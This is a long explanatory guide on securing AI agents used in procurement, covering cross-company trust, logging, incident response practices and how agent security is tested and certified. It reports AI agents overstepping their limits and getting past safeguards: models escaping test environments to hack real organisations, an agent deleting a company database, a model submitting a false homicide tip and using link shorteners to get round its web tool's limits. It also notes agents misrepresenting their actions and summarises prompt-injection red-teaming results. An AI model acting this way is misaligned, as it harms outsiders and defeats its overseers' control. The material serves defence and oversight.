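### When nobody is in charge of both agents

If an attacker takes over the supplier's sales agent, the manufacturer can remove the agent from its own list within minutes. But it can't cancel the supplier's keys, and A2A has no standard registry through which it could warn the supplier's other customers. Those customers will accept the agent's messages as genuine until the supplier notices the attack and cancels the keys.

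Blame is just as hard to assign. If the sales agent confirms an order at £840 but the invoice is for £1,040, each company can check only its own logs. The model behind the sales agent may belong to a third company, and the false figure may have come from the freight company's agent.

Mallah wants every action to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. He proposes an attestation system, similar to website certificates, that would let an agent verify another agent's identity, its underlying model, the scope of its authority and the legal person who controls it. In March 2026 he wrote that agents had no standard way to authenticate each other, check the authority behind an instruction or detect injected text. He overstated the first claim, since A2A already supported signed agent cards and caller authentication, but the other two problems remain.

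He also cites a bill in Ohio that would deny AI systems legal personhood and make developers, manufacturers and owners liable under ordinary negligence and product liability rules. Such a law would rule out blaming the agent, but a court would still have to divide the £200 difference between three or four companies.

A2A comes from the Linux Foundation, but parts of it come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), including the signature format and the convention for where to put the agent card. The IETF's Transaction Tokens are still unfinished and are meant for systems within one organisation.

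Until a common authority exists, the manufacturer and the supplier have to put the missing rules in their contract. They could exchange public keys when they sign it and agree that only a signed order confirmation is binding. The contract should give each side a phone number for reporting a compromised agent and a deadline, perhaps one hour, for suspending it. It should also make each company responsible for what its agent confirms, including errors that came from agents further down the chain. The supplier would then have to pay the £200 and recover it from the freight company if it can.

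## Monitoring agents and responding to incidents

A supplier can suspend a compromised agent within an hour only if somebody notices the problem. Settling a £200 dispute between two companies also requires a reliable record of what their agents did.

### What to record

For every action that matters, the manufacturer should record who asked for it, which agent took it, under what permission, what the agent had read, what it called, what happened and who approved it. The entry for a genuine £840 helmet payment could look like this:

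| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task number | 20417 |
| Person | Buyer B-112, logged in at 10:00 |
| Agent | Procurement agent, version 4.2, running copy 7 |
| Permission | Token issued at 10:05 for one draft of up to £1,000 to the supplier's registered account, valid until 10:07 |
| Input | Invoice email from outside the company, received at 09:52; the order; the contract; the saved note on carton sizes |
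| Tool call | 10:06, create draft payment: supplier number, order number, £840, account ending 4471 as printed on the invoice |
| Result | Account matches the register, all other checks passed, draft created |
| Approval | Finance clerk F-031 released the payment at 11:20 after seeing both account numbers |

Four systems each write part of this entry. The authorisation server records the person and the permission, the scaffolding records the input, the accounting system records the call and its result, and the approval screen records the clerk's decision. Each system adds the same task number so that an investigator can combine the parts.

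The input field is especially useful after a fraud. If an account number turns out to be false, the investigator can find the email it came from, then search for every other task that used that email. Running the task again is a poor substitute because the agent may act differently the second time.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning and flag any behaviour that doesn't match its stated intentions. The reasoning is worth keeping, but only as the agent's own account, since the agencies warn that agents can misrepresent what they did. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

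The manufacturer can run a simple version of this check every night by matching each draft payment in the accounting system to a tool call in the agent's log. If a draft has no matching call, someone may be using the agent's credentials elsewhere. If a call has no matching draft, the tool failed or a record is missing.

### Large logs and blind spots

According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, agent logs are hard to keep and read because of long chains of reasoning and large amounts of contextual data, much of it repetitive, loosely structured or of little use for oversight.

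The repetition comes partly from the agent's loop, because a log that saves the model's full input at every step saves the first email each time. If a task has 20 steps and each adds two pages, the log holds 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 pages. Saving each item once, with a reference each time it reappears in the input, takes 40 pages and loses no information. It also leaves fewer copies of personal data to protect. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging but don't prescribe a method.

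Tools may act outside the systems that the operator monitors. The procurement agent's log can show that it asked a supplier's agent for a delivery date, but not what that agent did next. For tools inside the company, the systems that receive the calls should keep their own logs. For outside tools, the manufacturer needs a contractual right to the vendor's records after an incident.

The agencies advise keeping agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, which affects where the logging software should run. A compromised agent that can execute code could forge or delete log entries if the software runs on the same machine and under the same account. A gateway between the agent and its tools is a better place for the software. The gateway can send each record to a store that lets it add entries but not change old ones.

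### Ten practices for incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a company that only deploys an agent should take from each stage.

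| Stage | Practices | Use to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | High, apart from controls on the model itself |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | High for its own systems, but the vendor has to monitor the model |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | High, though some of the evidence will be with the vendor |
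| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | High, and the check should include the agent's memory |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | High for practice 8; the others depend on the law and on how serious the incident is |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, and they "may also apply to deployers". The NSA (2026) went further in its press release and strongly encouraged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The document's own wording is the better guide, because some of the advice is useful only to developers. For example, the manufacturer has no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it doesn't need to look for ways an agent could copy them.

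Much of the first practice repeats controls that a careful deployer already has, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network addresses. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise building security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which makes a forgotten token an urgent problem. Their other addition is a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically.

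At a NIST workshop in May, Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of AWS, recommended four preparations. A company should list its non-human identities, map its data flows, document how its systems fail, and build a decision tree for containment. The manufacturer has most of the first two in its agent registry and workflow map. The tree should show what the company can switch off without stopping its business, and what it would cost to do nothing. For the procurement agent it might be:

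1. If a payment or an account number looks wrong, revoke the payment permission. Clerks can pay invoices by hand while the agent continues to search contracts.
2. If the agent has sent an unexpected email, block its outgoing mail too. Staff can send the orders.
3. If somebody is using the agent's credentials from another machine, revoke them everywhere.
4. If nobody knows the cause, pause every running copy and preserve its memory and logs.

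Anyone on duty should be able to take these steps without asking, since a needless pause only adds a few hours of clerical work. Restarting the agent deserves more thought. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, but only after being told the risks. In a small company, the agent's owner could decide whether to restart it.

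NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure, which an operator discards after each job. This stops an agent from leaving something behind for its next session, but it also deletes evidence an investigator would want. Before discarding a machine, the operator should copy the logs, and any files the agent changed, to separate storage. If an alert is open, the operator should keep the machine itself.

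The agencies also recommend drills. A useful first drill is to plant a harmless false invoice in an email and time how long staff take to notice it, revoke the payment permission and find every other task that used the email. A company that needs a fuller plan can use the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), which has a section on the responsibilities of AI providers and consumers.

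### What counts as a control incident

The October practices are for control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the actions don't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

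A test by the UK AI Security Institute fits the definition well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore treat actions resulting from prompt injection, and those of a deliberately backdoored model, as instructed.

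NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law or of security and acceptable use policies. The agencies explain that a control incident originates from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or information. The same event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

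| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | Yes. Nobody told it to, and the deletion was far outside its task | Yes. The company lost access to its data, and nobody had authorised the deletion |
| An attacker's text reportedly makes Cline's sorting agent give up a publishing token | No. The attacker instructed the agent | Yes |
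| A criminal's false invoice leads the procurement agent to draft a payment to the wrong account | Unclear | Yes for the supplier, whose mailbox the criminal took over; probably yes for the manufacturer, as the victim of a fraud |

The third case is difficult because the email contained a false claim but no command. If a request for payment counts as an attacker's instruction, the agent's action falls outside the definition. If it doesn't, someone still has to identify which limit the agent broke. The company had no rule about new accounts. It surely had an implicit policy of paying only its real suppliers, but the agent was trying to follow that policy.

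Excluding prompt injection makes sense for a developer that wants to know how often its models break rules by themselves, because it would learn less from a count that included attacks. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, had already counted attacks in which an AI system is the victim or target as cybersecurity incidents under NIST's working definition. An injected agent therefore belongs under the older procedures.

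A deployer should not rely on the definition to decide when to respond. When a strange payment appears, nobody knows whether it came from an injection, a lie or the model's own error, and finding out may take days. The manufacturer should start the same procedure for any unexpected action that moves money, data or access, and classify it afterwards. It should also log refused calls as possible near-misses. If the payment tool blocks a draft to an unregistered account, no money is lost, but only that one control prevented the loss.

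The NSA press release defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The Cline attack would count under this definition, but a breach that stayed inside a test environment might not. A contract that requires a vendor to report control incidents should quote the intended definition and list prompt injection separately.

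### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

On 9 October 2026, a week before the practices came out, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

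On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there as though it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

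Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. Most of the delay seems to have been in detection. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

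The police had the tip in their records, but nothing there led them to suspect that an AI model had sent it. A submitted form is ordinary web traffic, so a monitor that looks for signs of hacking is unlikely to flag it. It stands out only to a reviewer who knows that the agent had no legitimate reason to contact the police.

NIST's older definition could easily exclude this case too, because the tip didn't damage or expose any system, although a false report may break a law or a policy. The newer definition fits better, since NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident. Whether this incident was "significant" is debatable. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because of the police website's spam filter.

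Searches of old records can also miss incidents. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a fourth, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering files for an outside reviewer. The first search had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

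Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person working full time would need more than 70 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each, so some automated review is unavoidable at this scale.

The agencies are uneasy about depending on AI monitors. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests. Johnson reports that the October practices caution against relying on such systems alone.

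A deployer has an easier job, because a person can review all 20 or so of the procurement agent's costly or irreversible calls each day. The company can also separate reading from writing at the gateway. Anthropic's task needed random web pages, so a short list of permitted sites would not have worked, but a gateway could still have let the model read any page and held every form submission for review.

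A company should also consider these delays when deciding how long to keep its logs. Under a 60-day limit, the record of a false tip would have been deleted before anyone looked for it. The January incident took about seven months to surface. A year is a reasonable minimum for records of payments, outgoing messages and access changes, but the company can delete records of routine searches much sooner.

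### What affected outsiders can expect

An agent's mistake often harms someone who never chose to use the agent. Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell organisations to prepare for incidents by creating a channel through which affected third parties can report them. An operator that followed both would tell victims what had happened and respond to their reports.

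Even so, the criticism has merit. The practices are voluntary, so an affected company can't use them to demand a notice. All ten are for the organisation that runs the agent, and none covers what a company should do if it finds an unknown agent in its systems. A reporting channel helps only if the victim knows that an incident has happened and whose agent caused it, and the Philadelphia police knew neither.

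The guidance is also weak on severity. The agencies say that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but they leave common severity scores to future work and tell each organisation to set its own. The operator therefore grades harm that somebody else suffered. Anthropic considered the effects of its models' actions minimal, while the police said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

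Notifying a government or the public about an incident doesn't replace notifying the party harmed, such as a supplier whose confidential prices an agent has emailed to a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formal reports to a designated authority. Neither is a direct notice to the harmed party.

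The manufacturer can do more than the practices require with little effort. It can state in every email its agent sends that an agent wrote it, and include an address so the recipient knows whom to contact. It can also treat any effect on an outsider as serious enough to report, however small the loss looks to the company. The manufacturer should tell the supplier within a day what the agent sent, to whom, and what the company has switched off since. The notice should include the relevant log entries, because the supplier's own records will show nothing unusual.

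## Testing agents and judging whether the controls work

The manufacturer can learn a good deal about its controls from refused calls and incident drills, but only once the agent is running. An assessor, such as an internal auditor or a large customer's security team, often has to decide before then whether an agent is secure enough. The vendor may offer a policy document, a certificate and a test result, and each proves something different.

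### One payment limit and three kinds of evidence

In the helmet purchase, the buyer lets the procurement agent draft payments totalling up to £1,000. An assessor can ask whether this limit exists, whether it operates, and whether it prevents harm when somebody attacks the agent.

| Question | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit exist? | The rule in the accounting system's settings, and a list of who can change it | The rule may be switched off, or may only log breaches |
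| Does it operate? | Three months of payment records, plus test drafts in the live system | Nobody may have tried to get round it |
| Does it prevent harm under attack? | Results from testers who try to make the company lose more than £1,000 | The testers may have missed a route, or a later change may open one |

Payment records alone are weak evidence. If no draft ever came near £1,000, the records would look the same with the limit switched off. The assessor should submit one draft for £1,000.00 and another for £1,000.01 under separate grants, and check that the system accepts only the smaller one. The assessor should also submit two drafts of £600 at the same moment under one grant to test whether the software keeps a running total.

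To test whether the limit prevents harm, an assessor has to start from the possible loss. If the rule covers only the amount, the company can lose £840 to a false invoice even though the limit worked as designed. The limit also applies to each grant separately, so a buyer who issues ten grants a week puts £10,000 at risk each week. A vendor's statement that "payments are limited to £1,000" can be true and still mislead an assessor about both risks.

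### How 11% became 81%

Most published tests of agents measure how often an attacker can take control of the model's behaviour. In an early government example from January 2025, technical staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested "agent hijacking", their term for prompt injection through data that an agent reads.

CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes tests that used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers later tested CaMeL. AgentDojo's tasks take place in four simulated environments, including an office workspace. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across data containing instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

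The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

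An assessor who had seen only the 11% figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about seven. Running the old attack another thousand times would have made that figure more precise but would not have corrected the underestimate.

CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but both the rates and the damage varied widely. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It less often completed a long sequence that involved stealing files and demanding a ransom. An average over such tasks would not help the manufacturer much, because it needs separate rates for false payments and leaked prices.

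The model is now two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to today's agents. The jump from 11% to 81% still matters because it came from a change in the attackers' effort, on the same model and benchmark.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test, a public competition held with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

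In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. This requirement is sensible because the finance clerk in the false-invoice fraud also relied on what the agent told her. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

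These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, see how the agent responded, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% succeeded. An assessor who compares two vendors' figures should check that both vendors counted attempts the same way.

The participants had advantages over a real criminal, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Real attackers may get several turns, which the competition didn't test.

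Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successes.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester with a limited budget should therefore start with attacks that have beaten a strong model. CAISI also found that more capable models were not reliably more secure, so a buyer can't infer security from high scores on capability benchmarks.

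Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same report describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the scaffolding around the model. The results of such a contest are closer to what a deployer needs to know, because the manufacturer buys a whole agent and its losses depend on how all of it behaves.

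### What a clean result proves

Suppose a vendor reports that testers attacked its agent 100 times and never succeeded. By the same 3/*n* rule as for flawless orders, the attack success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

A low success rate per attempt can still be a high risk, because an attacker can easily send another email. The table shows the chance of at least one success if each attempt is independent.

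| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (best model in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 3% (still possible after 100 clean trials) | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The last row shows why a clean test of 100 trials is weak evidence that an agent can withstand repeated attacks. An agent could pass that test even if an attacker who made 100 attempts had a 95% chance of defeating it. To show that this attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the vendor would need about 5,840 clean trials.

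Both calculations assume that trials are independent and that the rate stays the same, and neither assumption is likely to be true. If each attack either always works or always fails, repeating four attacks 25 times each is closer to running four trials than 100. When CAISI's testers tried each of the five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost exactly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. Some tasks evidently remained much harder than others even after repeated attempts.

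Dependence can therefore make repeated attacks less dangerous than the table suggests. An operator may also notice the first few attempts and block the sender. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be far better than the first. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

A model update also weakens the figures, because the count of clean trials has to restart. The new model may well be more secure, but tests of the old one can't establish that.

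### Leaving the model out of the test

The payment limit avoids much of this uncertainty because ordinary software enforces it. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a comment to NIST from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the difference between traditional software and agents as central. Developers can see the decision boundaries of traditional software and test them exhaustively, whereas an agent's boundaries are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can inspect directly.

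Testers can therefore assume that an attacker controls the model. They replace the model with a short script that sends any tool calls they choose, using the agent's real credentials, and see what the accounting system accepts. If the system refuses every draft over the limit and every draft to an unregistered account, those two losses no longer depend on how often the model is hijacked. The script can run thousands of calls in an afternoon, and the same call should get the same result each time.

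An assessor should ask for this test first, because it takes little effort and a failure is conclusive. If a scripted call can send money to a criminal, the agent isn't secure enough to make payments, however well it scores on prompt injection tests.

The method works only where software can recognise the forbidden action. Software can compare two account numbers, but it can't reliably tell whether an email to a supplier reveals a competitor's price. For free text, the assessor has to rely on success rates again, despite their problems. The manufacturer could remove the free text, for example by using fixed order forms, or accept a risk that it can measure only roughly.

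### When to test again

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies say that many methods for evaluating agent security are still evolving. Results may change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real deployments. The agencies say these limitations can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

Their advice on testing is still useful despite that admission, because one successful attack proves that an agent is insecure, and the manufacturer can fix the route it used. A test in which every attack fails is weaker evidence that the agent is secure.

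The agencies advise testing agents at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, models and access to resources, and in different contexts, such as with and without other agents present. They also advise continuing evaluation throughout development and operation. For the procurement agent, an assessor might test with and without the clerk's approval, with three sets of tools, and with the finance agent connected or absent. If the assessor spreads 100 trials over these twelve combinations, each gets about eight, and eight trials without a successful attack are still consistent with a true attack success rate of 31%. It makes more sense to run most of the trials on the combination the company will use and a few on each of the others to look for surprises.

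Retesting everything after each change would be too expensive for most companies, so the effort should depend on the change:

- **After any change to the agent or its settings:** rerun the scripted calls and a saved set of old attacks. This takes hours and shows whether something that used to work has broken.
- **After a new model, tool or permission:** have people develop new attacks for the changed system. Saved attacks can't replace this step, as the 11% result showed.
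- **After a vendor claims to have fixed a weakness by retraining:** test variations of the original attack as well as the attack itself. Hayum and colleagues warn that it is hard to confirm that such a fix works in other contexts.

The manufacturer's contract should also require the vendor to announce new model versions in advance, and the manufacturer should keep the agent at its old level of access until it has finished testing the new version. If the vendor can't promise notice, testing on a schedule is the next best option.

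### What auditors already check

Auditors can give a company reasonable evidence that an agent's controls exist and operate, because they have done this for other software for years. In the US, many suppliers show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the controls over a company's information systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers how they operated over a period. For the payment limit, the manufacturer should ask for a Type 2 report and check that it covers the agent.

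The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising the SOC 2 criteria. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (isaacobannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

AIUC-1 is a certification specifically for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), audits and certifies agents and also offers insurance for them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, AIUC first helps the applicant close gaps in its policies and technology, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the certification, says that an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration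 and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts. To keep the certificate, a company needs attack tests every quarter and a review of its controls every year.

In principle, this covers all three questions about the payment limit. The audit can show that the limit exists and operates, and the attack tests can show whether it holds. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC began to offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination. The following month BlackLine, which sells software for company finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). That kind of product is similar to the procurement agent, so the manufacturer could reasonably ask its own vendor for the same certificate.

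It should then read the scope carefully. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. A certificate for an agent that only reads invoices wouldn't cover one that drafts payments. Also, if the vendor installs a new model every month, the quarterly attack tests will miss two out of three.

AIUC's roles may also conflict, since it helps applicants prepare, tests the result, and accredits the auditors, whom the vendor then chooses. Insurance could counter this, because an insurer that pays for losses has a reason to fail weak agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself bears. Most available descriptions of the scheme come from organisations that developed it or sell audits against it, so an assessor should also ask for the test results, including the number of attempts and successes, the version tested,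 and the tools connected.

### The US deadlines for auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

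By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings a year later.

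The standards due in January are also internal, so the six companies could each set a different minimum. An auditor can establish whether a company met its own standard, but that standard may not require much.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews. Her own firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the objection is sound. It also applies to AIUC-1, for which Schellman is an accredited auditor, because AIUC tests applicants after helping them fix gaps. The separate audit reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. A second auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that rules would also protect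 careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors.

These commitments apply to companies that develop models, so they don't directly cover the manufacturer. An audit of a developer's safety controls can't show whether a helmet factory's accounting system enforces its payment limit. The commitments may still help the manufacturer, for example by producing better information about how a model behaves under attack, if developers share it with customers.

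### A conformity mark without agreed tests

A conformity mark is a label showing that a product meets a stated set of requirements. The case for a mark for agents is mainly practical. A small company can't run 5,840 trials or organise a contest with 464 participants, and every buyer that tests the same product repeats the others' work. Without a mark, many buyers will just trust the vendor. Auditors can already check much of what a mark would cover, such as tokens, logs and payment limits.

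There is no standard test of whether an agent's security controls work. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to assess the security of a particular agent system. Two laboratories using different attacks may report attack success rates of 11% and 81% for the same model, and a vendor will prefer the laboratory that reports the lower rate. A fixed test would make results comparable, but developers would train their models to pass it while attackers switched to other methods.

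Hayum and colleagues also point out that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks, depending on what they read, what they can do and who checks them. They see no configuration that suits every deployment. This counts against a simple security mark, which can't account for an access token with broad permissions that a customer adds the next day. The mark could even make things worse if the customer relaxed other controls because of it.

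These objections are convincing against a mark that means "this agent is secure", but much weaker against one that certifies particular controls in a particular set-up. For example, a laboratory could test version 4.2 of an agent, connected to a named accounting system, on the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model. It could then truthfully state that the agent could not draft a payment above its limit or to an unregistered account in that test. Two competent laboratories should agree on that result, because it doesn't depend on how well they attack the model.

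The certificate should report resistance to prompt injection as a dated measurement, with the number of attempts and the kind of attacker, rather than as a pass. This measurement should lapse when the vendor changes the model or adds a tool, like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. Buyers may find this less attractive than a simple label. Frequent retesting is also costly, which favours large vendors, and Desai warns that expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers. Cheap scripted tests could be enough for basic certification, and only agents that can move money, publish information or delete records would also need attack tests by people.
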